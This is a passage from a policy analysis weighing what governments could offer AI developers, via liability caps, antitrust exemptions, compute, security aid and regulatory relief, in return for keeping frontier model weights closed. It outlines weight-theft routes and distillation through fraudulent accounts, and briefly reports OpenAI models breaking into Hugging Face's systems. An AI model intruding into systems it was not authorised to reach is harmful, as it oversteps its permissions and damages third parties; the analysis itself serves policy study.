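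A liability cap that covers both open and closed developers could weaken the incentive to keep weights closed. If publishing doubled the chance of the judgment to 1 percent, the cap would be worth $150 million to A with open weights and $75 million with closed ones. A would then need $675 million to stay closed instead of $600 million. The Illinois bill and the White House framework carry this risk because neither distinguishes between open and closed models.

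### Whether a shield makes developers careless

The main objection to any shield is that developers take care partly because they might have to pay damages. Suppose A runs a safety program that costs $30 million, and that dropping it would raise the chance of the $20 billion judgment from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Without a cap, dropping the program would add $40 million to A's expected liability, so A keeps it. With the $5 billion cap, dropping it would add only $10 million, so A saves money by doing so. The law professor Gabriel Weil objected similarly to the Illinois bill, telling Munis that developers would get "near total protection" for meeting a very weak requirement.

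Defenders of safe harbors reply that the government can require the care directly. If Congress made A keep its program to qualify for the cap, the chance of the judgment would stay at 0.5 percent. The cap would still be worth $75 million to A, compared with $95 million if A could drop the program.

Price-Anderson partly supports this reply. Inspectors check reactors whether or not anybody sues, and the shared pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators created an institute that inspects and rates one another's plants. But nuclear regulators can draw on decades of operating experience when they decide what to require. Nobody yet knows which precautions matter most for a frontier model, and the developer usually knows more than the official writing the conditions. The threat of a lawsuit makes a developer use that knowledge even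 when no rule requires it. The conditions also need enforcement, and Munis found that the Illinois bill requires a safety plan without providing a way to enforce it.

A promise to keep weights closed would not be a sufficient condition. It prevents one kind of harm, but OpenAI still controlled the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A careful statute would also require outside testing, proof that A could pay the first $5 billion, and reasonable security against theft, and it would withdraw the cap if A had been reckless.

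Victims might reasonably ask for the full nuclear bargain, with payment up to the cap and no need to prove fault. That could leave A with no reason to accept. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a $20 billion disaster, and victims would win one lawsuit in four. A then has the same 0.5 percent chance of a judgment as before, and its expected cost is $100 million. If it instead had to pay $5 billion after every such disaster, its expected cost would also be $100 million. A would save nothing on average, although it would no longer risk a judgment above $5 billion and victims would be more certain of payment.

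### An antitrust harbor that could buy closure or openness

Antitrust law limits what competing firms may agree on or tell each other, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading AI laboratories that cooperating on safety would draw scrutiny from regulators.

Rivals distill closed models through false accounts with several developers at once. Each developer sees only its own part of the campaign, so all of them would benefit from comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation, according to Just Security. He also said that distillation had helped reduce the American lead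 over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help one another counter listed dangers, including foreign theft or distillation and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. It would also cover agreements to delay releases, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Any company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. The bill would not permit companies to use information sharing as cover for fixing prices or dividing markets.

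The Just Security article argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely, though it was written by people who helped develop a similar earlier proposal. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large developers' request for an exemption "a ruse."

Open and closed developers could both use the exemption, but the part on distillation would help closed developers more, because anyone can download an open model and copy it without a false account. By making distillation harder, the exemption would make staying closed more profitable, even if it did not require developers to promise to do so.

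Congress could limit the antitrust exemption for sharing information about attackers to firms that keep all their frontier weights closed. But this information is most useful when every target shares it. Amazon and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also publish model weights, so this condition might lead them to stop sharing. Requiring closed weights only for models with dangerous capabilities would probably keep them participating.

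The same exemption could instead be conditional on releasing weights. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed that laboratories claiming an antitrust safe harbor should have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers now turn to Chinese open models partly because American companies release theirs too irregularly to plan around. Regular American releases would also let many hosting companies compete to run the same model, which would push the price toward the cost of computing.

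This bargain reverses the additionality problem for the three invented firms. A and B already want to publish, so they could claim the safe harbor for doing what they had planned. C would earn $200 million less by publishing, so it would agree only if the safe harbor were worth at least that much to it. A government that wanted closure would instead have to persuade A and B.

One law can serve both aims if the risk evaluation determines which promise applies to each model. A developer would publish on schedule the models that passed and keep the others closed. Congress would have to write both conditions before granting the exemption. The Schiff-Banks bill requires neither promise, so if it passed in that form, developers could cooperate against distillation without committing to anything on weights in return.

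## Access to public compute, land and power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a small city uses. The federal government owns supercomputers and a lot of land, and its agencies issue many of the permits that a large data center needs. It could offer an AI firm computing time, land or permits if the firm promises to keep its weights closed. Several other governments already give AI developers computing time, but the best-known programs that set a condition about weights favor publishing them.

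### Chips for small firms, power for large ones

In the invented example, the government offers 50 million accelerator-hours to A. An accelerator-hour is one chip running for one hour. The table shows how long several systems would take to supply that amount if they did nothing else. It uses the chip counts their operators have announced, and some of those chips are much faster than others.

| System | Accelerators | Time to supply 50 million hours |
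|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource | 5,448 | 382 days |
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 | 87 days |
| El Capitan, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory | about 44,500 | 47 days |
| Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 | 21 days |
| Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, as of 2025 | about 200,000 | 10 days |
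| Google chips available to Anthropic under a 2025 agreement | up to 1 million | 2 days |

The two developers' figures are from 2025 and are probably higher now. A firm that can supply itself with 50 million hours in a few days will not change its release policy to get them from the state. A startup like Reflection might, because it would gain far more from public chips than Anthropic would, although it would have to give up the openness it advertises.

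Large developers have more trouble getting electricity. *Special Compute Zones*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, argued that easier and faster access to energy was the most valuable benefit the United States could offer them. It put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of electricity at only 5 percent of that. A shortage of electricity can therefore idle equipment that costs far more. At those prices, 100,000 chips that waited six months for power would waste about $560 million, nearly as much as A gives up by staying closed. A firm that saw the delay coming would buy its chips later and lose less on them, but it would still earn nothing from the data center in the meantime.

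Anthropic has likewise complained of "yearslong delays" in building data centers and the power plants and lines that serve them. A developer that already keeps its weights closed would readily promise to continue in exchange for faster permits. But Amazon and Meta, which also build huge data centers, publish model weights, and faster construction may be one of the few benefits large enough to interest them in a promise to keep weights closed.

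The federal government can't deliver all of this by itself. Utilities and regional grid operators control most connections to the grid, and state and local governments issue their own permits. Federal agencies have the most influence over projects on federal land.

### The Biden order on federal sites

The United States came closest to this kind of bargain with Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that they could lease for frontier AI data centers. Developers would compete for the leases. Agencies would try to issue all the construction permits by the end of 2025, and the winning developers would aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

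The order did not offer cheap land. Developers had to pay fair market value for it, as well as the cost of environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They stood to gain a suitable site and an earlier opening date. In return, they had to accept ten kinds of lease terms, which included these:

- They would follow government standards for protecting model weights and other property at the site from cyber, supply-chain and physical threats.
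- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the national-security risks of models developed or stored there.
- They would report who financed the data center and its models, and limit the role of investors whom the departments considered a security risk.
- They would give the government access to the models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.
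- They would plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms.
- They would obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

None of the ten terms expressly barred publication, so a developer could have protected its weights from theft during training and then published them at launch. When choosing the winners, the departments had to consider each applicant's plans for "commercializing or otherwise deploying" its intellectual property, including model weights. Officials could have used that criterion to favor firms that promised to stay closed, or equally to favor open developers, since they also had to consider the effect on competition.

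The testing and security terms applied only to models and property at the site or connected with work there. A developer could have avoided them by training its next model elsewhere. A lease meant to secure a promise not to release weights would have to cover all of the firm's frontier models, wherever it trained them.

### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order, including its security and testing terms, on July 23, 2025, before construction was due to start. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements."

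The replacement, Executive Order 14318, appears in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A data center project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. Projects that protect national security or that a department designates can also qualify. The order offers them several kinds of help:

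- financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the project produces;
- shorter environmental reviews and closer tracking of permits;
- sites on federal land, including military bases.

Trump's order does not require developers to protect model weights, submit their models for testing or give the government access to them. The day after he signed it, the Energy Department named four of its properties as sites for AI data centers, continuing the previous administration's offer of federal land. By early 2026 the federal government was again attaching conditions to land and faster permits, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*.

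An official who wanted a promise not to release model weights could try to write it into one of these loans or leases. Firm A should insist on a signed agreement, because an executive order alone would give it little protection.

### Faster building in return for stronger security

The Institute for Progress wanted the government to ask more of developers than the Biden order had. It proposed "Special Compute Zones," where developers could quickly build clusters that use at least 5 gigawatts, about as much power as several large nuclear reactors produce. The government would help finance the power plants and speed up permits. It would also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put defense needs ahead of other orders, to give turbines and transformers priority. In return, developers would protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers.

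The think tank reasoned that developers spend too little on security because they are racing each other. A firm that slows down to protect its weights may fall behind a rival that doesn't, even though a theft would harm the whole country. If firms need strong security to get power quickly, a firm no longer loses time by protecting its weights. The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, is a precedent. Recipients had to promise not to expand certain manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department could take money back if they broke the terms.

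The Institute for Progress criticized Biden's order for doing too little to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages, allowing only clean power, and setting security rules that were too weak. Trump's order sped up permits and allowed gas and coal, but it removed the security rules instead of strengthening them.

Faster permits would be harder to trade for a promise not to release weights than for a promise to secure them. Developers of closed models already want to prevent theft, so the permits only have to compensate them for the extra effort. To keep A from publishing, the permits would have to make up for the loss of a $600 million business plan. It still makes sense for the government to ask for both promises together, since it would gain little by helping A protect weights from foreign spies if A then published them.

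Local residents may object to either bargain. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that existing zones, which give companies tax breaks for investing in an area, are not accountable to the community and rarely benefit residents. That criticism is about state tax zones, not federal security bargains, but a federal zone could have the same fault because its main benefit would be national while the data center and its power plant would be local.

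### What other governments ask for

The European Union offers developers free time on its supercomputers through centers called AI Factories. EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs the machines, generally asks users to acknowledge the help, contribute to events and file a report, though individual calls can add conditions. Those general terms let developers publish or withhold their weights. A firm like A would probably be too big for the scheme, because the free industrial access is for small and medium-sized firms, including startups (ADR Association, 2025). According to EXCELLERAT's *Open calls and funding*, the largest of the three tiers starts at 50,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of what A would receive in the example.

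The EU is stricter about openness when it provides compute for a frontier model. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to train a model with at least 400 billion weights. The contest offered the winner up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists open weights among the requirements. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

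South Korea also used public computing power to encourage openness. In June 2025, it announced that teams in its national model program would release their models as open source, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. When officials selected the first five teams that August, they gave them credit for plans to let other companies use the models commercially, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

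In October 2026 South Korea announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, most of it intended for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The science minister said the country needed the project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government plans to take shares in the venture so that the public eventually receives part of the returns (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Officials had not yet settled its structure, and Nam mentions no decision about publishing the weights. But a state that owns shares can profit from a closed model, so it has less reason to insist on an open one.

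India's AI Mission subsidizes developers' chip rental costs. When the government chose the startup Soket for support in 2025, it described the company's planned model as open source. Other recipients may have different terms. The UK's AI Research Resource mainly serves researchers, whose public funders usually require them to make their papers free to read, but this requirement doesn't determine whether they release model weights.

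### Whether public money should buy public models

The usual argument for these rules is that taxpayers who have paid for a model shouldn't have to pay a company again to use it. Publishing the weights also spreads the benefit among many firms and keeps the model available if its developer goes bankrupt. Kim (2026) says in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that the decisive issue in South Korea is how much authority the public keeps after the government spends the money.

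Governments do not always apply this principle. They pay for weapons research and keep the results secret because publication would harm the taxpayers who funded it. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and companies have generally been able to keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. If A's model could help someone make a pathogen, the public may benefit more if A keeps the weights closed than if anyone can download them for free.

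The claim to the weights is strongest when the state pays for most of the model, and weaker when it gives a modest discount to a private project. In either case, the public can get a return without the weights being published. The Biden order asked for government access to the models and spare computing power for small firms, and South Korea plans to take shares. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that winners of an earlier EU contest had to either release their models under an open license for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A could accept the second option, provided the findings did not teach others how to reproduce a dangerous ability.

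### What the chips would be worth to firm A

Suppose the government sells A the 50 million hours over two years at $2 an hour below the market price. The offer is worth

B = 50 million × $2 = $100 million.

That is a sixth of what A gives up by keeping its weights closed, and a third of what firm B gives up.

The South Korean program gives some idea of market prices. Officials valued six months of rented chips at about 40 billion won ($30 million) for each of three teams, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. If each team gets about 1,000 chips and runs them constantly, the price is nearly $7 an hour per chip, and a $2 discount would be about 30 percent. Prices in the United States may differ, and they change quickly as new chips arrive.

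The discount is worth the full $100 million only if A would have bought all those hours anyway. If it needs just 20 million hours, it saves $40 million, unless the contract lets it resell the rest. A startup that could not rent enough chips elsewhere at any price might value the offer at more than $100 million, because it could not otherwise train its model.

The government should also compare the offer with a cash payment. If it rents chips at the market price and passes them on at a discount, it spends $100 million and A gains at most $100 million. Cash would be simpler and would let A buy whatever it needed most. Providing chips is better than cash if the government already has spare machines or can obtain them more cheaply than A can. If the machines are not spare, scientists lose time on them, and fifty million chip-hours would occupy all of El Capitan for more than six weeks.

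Giving A compute in return can also increase the danger that the government is trying to limit, because A can use it to train a more capable model and publish the weights when the two years end. The contract could prevent this by requiring A to keep any model trained with public compute closed until independent testers clear it, even after the rest of the promise expires.

### Stopping delivery after a breach

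The government can deliver computing time in installments and cut it off within a day if A breaks its promise. South Korea already provides support in stages. In August 2026 it eliminated the startup Motif from its program and gave the next six months of chips to the three remaining teams. Motif was eliminated because its model scored lower on usefulness and ease of use, not because it had broken a promise, but the government could still end its support without having to recover anything.

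With equal monthly installments, A would receive about 2.1 million hours a month, worth $4.2 million. If it published its weights at the end of month 18, the government could withhold the last 12.5 million hours and save $25 million. Losing those hours would hardly deter a firm that stood to gain $500 million by publishing, so the contract would still need a clawback.

A steady supply may not suit A either. Fifty million chip-hours spread evenly over two years would run only about 2,850 chips at a time, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000. If A used 25,000 chips at once, it would finish its allotment in 83 days, and the government would have nothing left to withhold for the other 21 months. The government could instead let A use the chips whenever it liked at the market price, and refund $100 million in monthly instalments for as long as A kept its promise.

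A permit is much harder to take back. Once A has built a data center, it has received the permit's main benefit, the time saved. Revoking the permit would idle billions of dollars of equipment and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so A might reasonably doubt that any official would do it.

A lease or loan gives the government a workable penalty. The government could lease A the land at full market rent and return part of the rent each year that A kept its weights closed, or lend to A at an interest rate that rose if A released them. If A broke its promise, it would pay more, but the data center could keep running.

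## Security assistance

A developer can keep its promise not to publish its weights and still have them stolen. Suppose firm A, the hypothetical developer that wants $600 million to stay closed for two years, withholds its model as promised, but criminals copy the weights in month five and post them online. The promise would then protect nothing for its remaining 19 months. Helping A guard its weights would reward the firm and also protect the secrecy the government had paid for.

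Security assistance also favors closure, even if its terms don't require it. Protection from theft is useful only while the weights are secret, because anyone can download published weights. It therefore raises K, the gain from staying closed, and barely changes P, the gain from publishing. By contrast, cheap chips or a general liability cap would help a firm whether or not it publishes.

### Attackers and security levels

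*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), provides the usual standard for judging weight security. It sorts attackers into five classes and describes the security needed to stop each. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which real attackers had already used. These range from exploiting known software flaws to bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device.

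| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access only for staff who need it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Protection of the weights even while in use; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
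| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks; security equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

Weights are easier to guard than many secrets because the files are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank paper, points out that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. If a firm's weights filled two terabytes and its hardware limited transfers out of storage to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate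 work.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can give some of them away. A rival that learned A's methods could build a similar model without A's weights, though it would still have to pay for the training.

In 2024, RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) not yet possible and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* had described SL5 facilities that could be built with proven technology. These facilities only run finished models, and some of their connections carry data in only one direction. A developer would still have to protect its weights during training and research, when its staff need more access to them.

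The levels are only a rough guide. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections, called ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4, including measures to keep non-state attackers from stealing the weights. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still aimed only to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use unknown software flaws, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet a standard that covered them.

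Less capable intruders have already gained partial access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including one it had not released to the public. They could access that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and said the contractors had not reached any weights.

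Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models with particular abilities, but it doesn't show what level of security Google has achieved. It recommends somewhat more than SL2 for models that could greatly help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon probably couldn't break into a well-defended company. But they could still get the weights if a more skilled thief sold or posted them.

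Outsiders can't easily check developers' claims about their security. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 but described that level as inadequate. It called xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state thieves "very implausible."

Google says its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now makes a similar argument about some of its own earlier commitments. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends security level 4 (SL4) to the industry. A government could help all frontier developers improve their security at once, so that none would fall behind its rivals by doing so.

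An official would also need a standard to write into the contract. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft on AI data centers, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft follows the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on an SL5 standard for defense against states. The SL5 standard comes from a task force of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data center operators and national security leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

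Until officials finish a standard, the contract could set a practical test. A government team, starting with an ordinary employee's access, would try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. The firm would have to detect and stop the attempt.

### What only a state can supply

A can buy locks, encryption and good security testers. It can't buy several other kinds of help:

- **Threat intelligence.** An agency that spies on foreign hackers may learn which company they plan to attack before the company notices anything. It often can't pass on the warning without endangering its source, so A would need some employees with security clearances.
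- **Staff vetting.** A can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but only the government can search its intelligence files. It normally clears people for work with classified information, so vetting staff merely to protect a company's weights might need new legal authority.
- **Classified testing.** Government hackers can attack A's systems with methods that private testers don't know.
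- **Action against foreign services.** The government can arrest spies, expel diplomats and disable hackers' servers. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and 2023, so the conviction may deter others but came too late to keep those files secret.

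### What American agencies provide now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with help from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, confirms the flaws they find, decides which to fix first, and helps distribute the fixes.

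The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun receiving reports of flaws. Gold Eagle cannot make a company fix a flaw. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The missing detail on data protection should worry A, because foreign hackers would value a list of unfixed flaws.

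Experts told Geller (2026) that the government had oversold Gold Eagle, an AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse, although it could help organizations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The White House later left CISA out of its separate AI task force. Experts worried that this could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

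Gold Eagle protects weights only indirectly. Ordinary software controls access to A's weights, so fixing flaws in that software faster would close some of the routes to them. Faster fixes would not stop a bribed employee or a hacker using an unreported flaw.

The June order also directs the NSA to run classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and to share the results with developers where appropriate. These tests measure the danger a model poses to other people's systems, so A would need a separate test of its own security. If A gives the government access to a model for pre-release review, the order calls for safeguards against hackers and untrustworthy insiders.

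Some government assistance predates the order. The NSA offers many defense contractors free threat intelligence and scans of their internet-facing systems, and the FBI briefs companies about foreign espionage. Neither these programs nor the order requires a firm to keep its weights closed to get help, and the order gives A no right to assistance that a court would enforce.

### Copying a model through its answers

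Distillation, one of RAND's 38 methods of attack, doesn't require stealing the weights. A rival opens accounts, sends the closed model many prompts and saves the answers. It then discards the poor answers and trains its own model to make the rest more likely. The rival still needs a capable model to start with, but it avoids much of the expense of teaching it to write code, reason and use tools.

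The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation mainly closes the costly final gap between a strong model and a near-frontier one. It says Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own. Distillation can also be lawful. Sequoia says the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of refining Inkling, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers this way.

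US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Axios that his agency considered Chinese distillation of American models a form of intellectual property theft, and OpenAI has issued similar warnings. Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that Chinese developers built independently.

The most detailed public allegations come from the companies that say rivals copied them. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Account records can show that somebody harvested answers on a large scale, but not how much of a later model's ability came from those answers. Anthropic's figures therefore do not settle the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. To measure that, investigators would need Moonshot's training records, or would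 have to train similar models with and without the disputed data.

Anthropic has run experiments of roughly that kind on its own defenses. According to the blog account of its August report, it trained base models on records of Claude's work and measured how much they improved. It then tested two defenses that use shorter paraphrases to replace Claude's reasoning and the text it writes between steps of a task. The defenses clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The defenses covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. It defines a successful attack as one that yields a real improvement from roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. A campaign of about 10,000 transcripts could easily go unnoticed in a popular service's ordinary traffic.

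A firm that promises not to release its weights will still sell access to its model, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. This practice, called distillation, makes the promise less valuable. Suppose a foreign rival would need 12 months to match the firm's model on its own but only five with those answers. If the rival then publishes its own weights, the promise delays public access to a comparable model by five months instead of 12. Keeping the weights closed still helps because the firm can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, which it could not do once the weights were public.

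The release clause described earlier ignores models distilled from A's, so that A cannot escape the contract by arranging a copy of its own model. If a foreign firm published such a copy, A would remain bound, and the government would keep paying it to withhold abilities that anyone could download. The contract should therefore release both sides if A had maintained the agreed defenses and an independent tester finds the copy at least as dangerous as A's model.

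To defend against distillation together, developers would have to share account records quickly, which is why they want protection from antitrust law. They would also need similar identity checks, or distillers would move to the developer with the weakest ones. Internet companies could help block the intermediary servers that disguise where requests come from, and intelligence agencies might be able to identify who runs them. Customers would lose some privacy. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect cyber and biological misuse spread over many requests. The same data could reveal distillation, but some customers had chosen a service that kept none of their data.

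Sequoia expects enforcement to slow distillation but not end it, and proposes that American developers also sell licenses to train on their models' answers. Buyers would be verified American or allied companies. Their access would lag behind the frontier and could exclude dangerous biological and cyber skills. The license income would raise K for a firm like A. But a licensee could publish the model it trained, so the exclusions would have to keep those skills out of that model.

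Better defenses against distillation can make stealing a model's weights more tempting. Anthropic's August report warns that theft becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close other routes to a model's abilities. A government that helps a developer block distillation should expect to spend more on guarding the weights.

### What the help costs

A firm that relies on security agencies has to let them study its systems. Relations with a government customer can deteriorate badly, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. An agency that knew where A kept its weights and who could reach them would have more power over A. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries where intelligence services operate against domestic organizations. The NSA also has divided interests, since it fixes some software flaws and keeps others secret to use against foreign targets.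 A should insist that its security data go only to defensive staff and that the contract forbid using the data in other disputes.

Stronger security would also change how A works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require intensive vetting, isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. Those conditions could drive away researchers, especially foreign ones who can't get clearances.

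Classified tests would also reduce what the public learns, which is already limited. Anthropic's August report lists ten measures that protect its weights but withholds caveats about six of them, without saying which six. The company may have good reason to keep them from attackers, but readers can't tell how well the measures work. The government could have a cleared inspector publish the security level A had reached and give the details to Congress in private.

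### What it would be worth to firm A

Suppose, with invented figures, that A sees a 5 percent chance that somebody will steal its weights during the two years. A theft would cost it $3 billion in lost business. Government help would reduce the chance to 3 percent, so it is worth

B = (0.05 − 0.03) × $3 billion = $60 million.

That is a tenth of what firm A gives up by staying closed and a fifth of what firm B gives up. Even perfect protection would be worth only $150 million to A. If the new security rules cost A $40 million by slowing its research, the help would be worth $20 million. A should also exclude from the help's value anything it could already get as a defense contractor.

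The public might gain far more from the help than A does. If a theft would also cause $10 billion in damage to other people, the help would prevent $200 million of that damage on average. The government could then reasonably spend $150 million on protecting A, even though A values the protection at only $60 million.

Firm C would keep its weights closed without any inducement, so paying it to do so would mostly waste money. Helping C with security would still make its weights safer.

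That public benefit makes it hard to use security help as a bargaining tool. If C refused to sign a promise not to publish, withholding the help would leave a dangerous model easier to steal, so C would probably expect the government to give in. An official could resolve this by giving threat warnings and basic security tests to every developer with dangerous closed models, and reserving expensive help, such as a specially built SL5 data center, for firms that promise not to publish. The government has good reason not to build such a data center for a firm that might post the same weights online a year later.

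## Regulatory relief

A government can also reward a firm by reducing its regulatory burden. In return for a promise not to release model weights, it could exempt the firm from a rule, review its models faster, replace several states' rules with one federal rule, or presume that the firm complies with the law once it passes a simpler test. This relief would cost the Treasury almost nothing, but it is valuable only to firms that regulation burdens, and American law places few burdens on frontier developers. The burden most likely to delay a launch is a federal review that applies only to closed models, so a developer can now avoid it by publishing its weights.

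### The rules in force

As of late 2026, Congress has not required developers to test frontier models or get permission before releasing them. The main binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish information about each new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

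The California law still applies to a developer that posts its model's weights, because it counts a model as deployed once others may use, modify or copy it. Complying takes staff time but doesn't delay a launch, since the law doesn't require an official's approval. Firm A would therefore give up very little in exchange for an exemption.

The federal review can hold up a launch. President Trump created it in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the same order that set up the clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the White House text, the review works as follows:

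1. The NSA uses its classified tests of models' cyber abilities to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
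4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public launch, and the order does not specify how long the partners' preview must last. A firm could wait more than a month to launch publicly, or lose no time if it was still finishing the model.

The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing AI models. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to stop a release.

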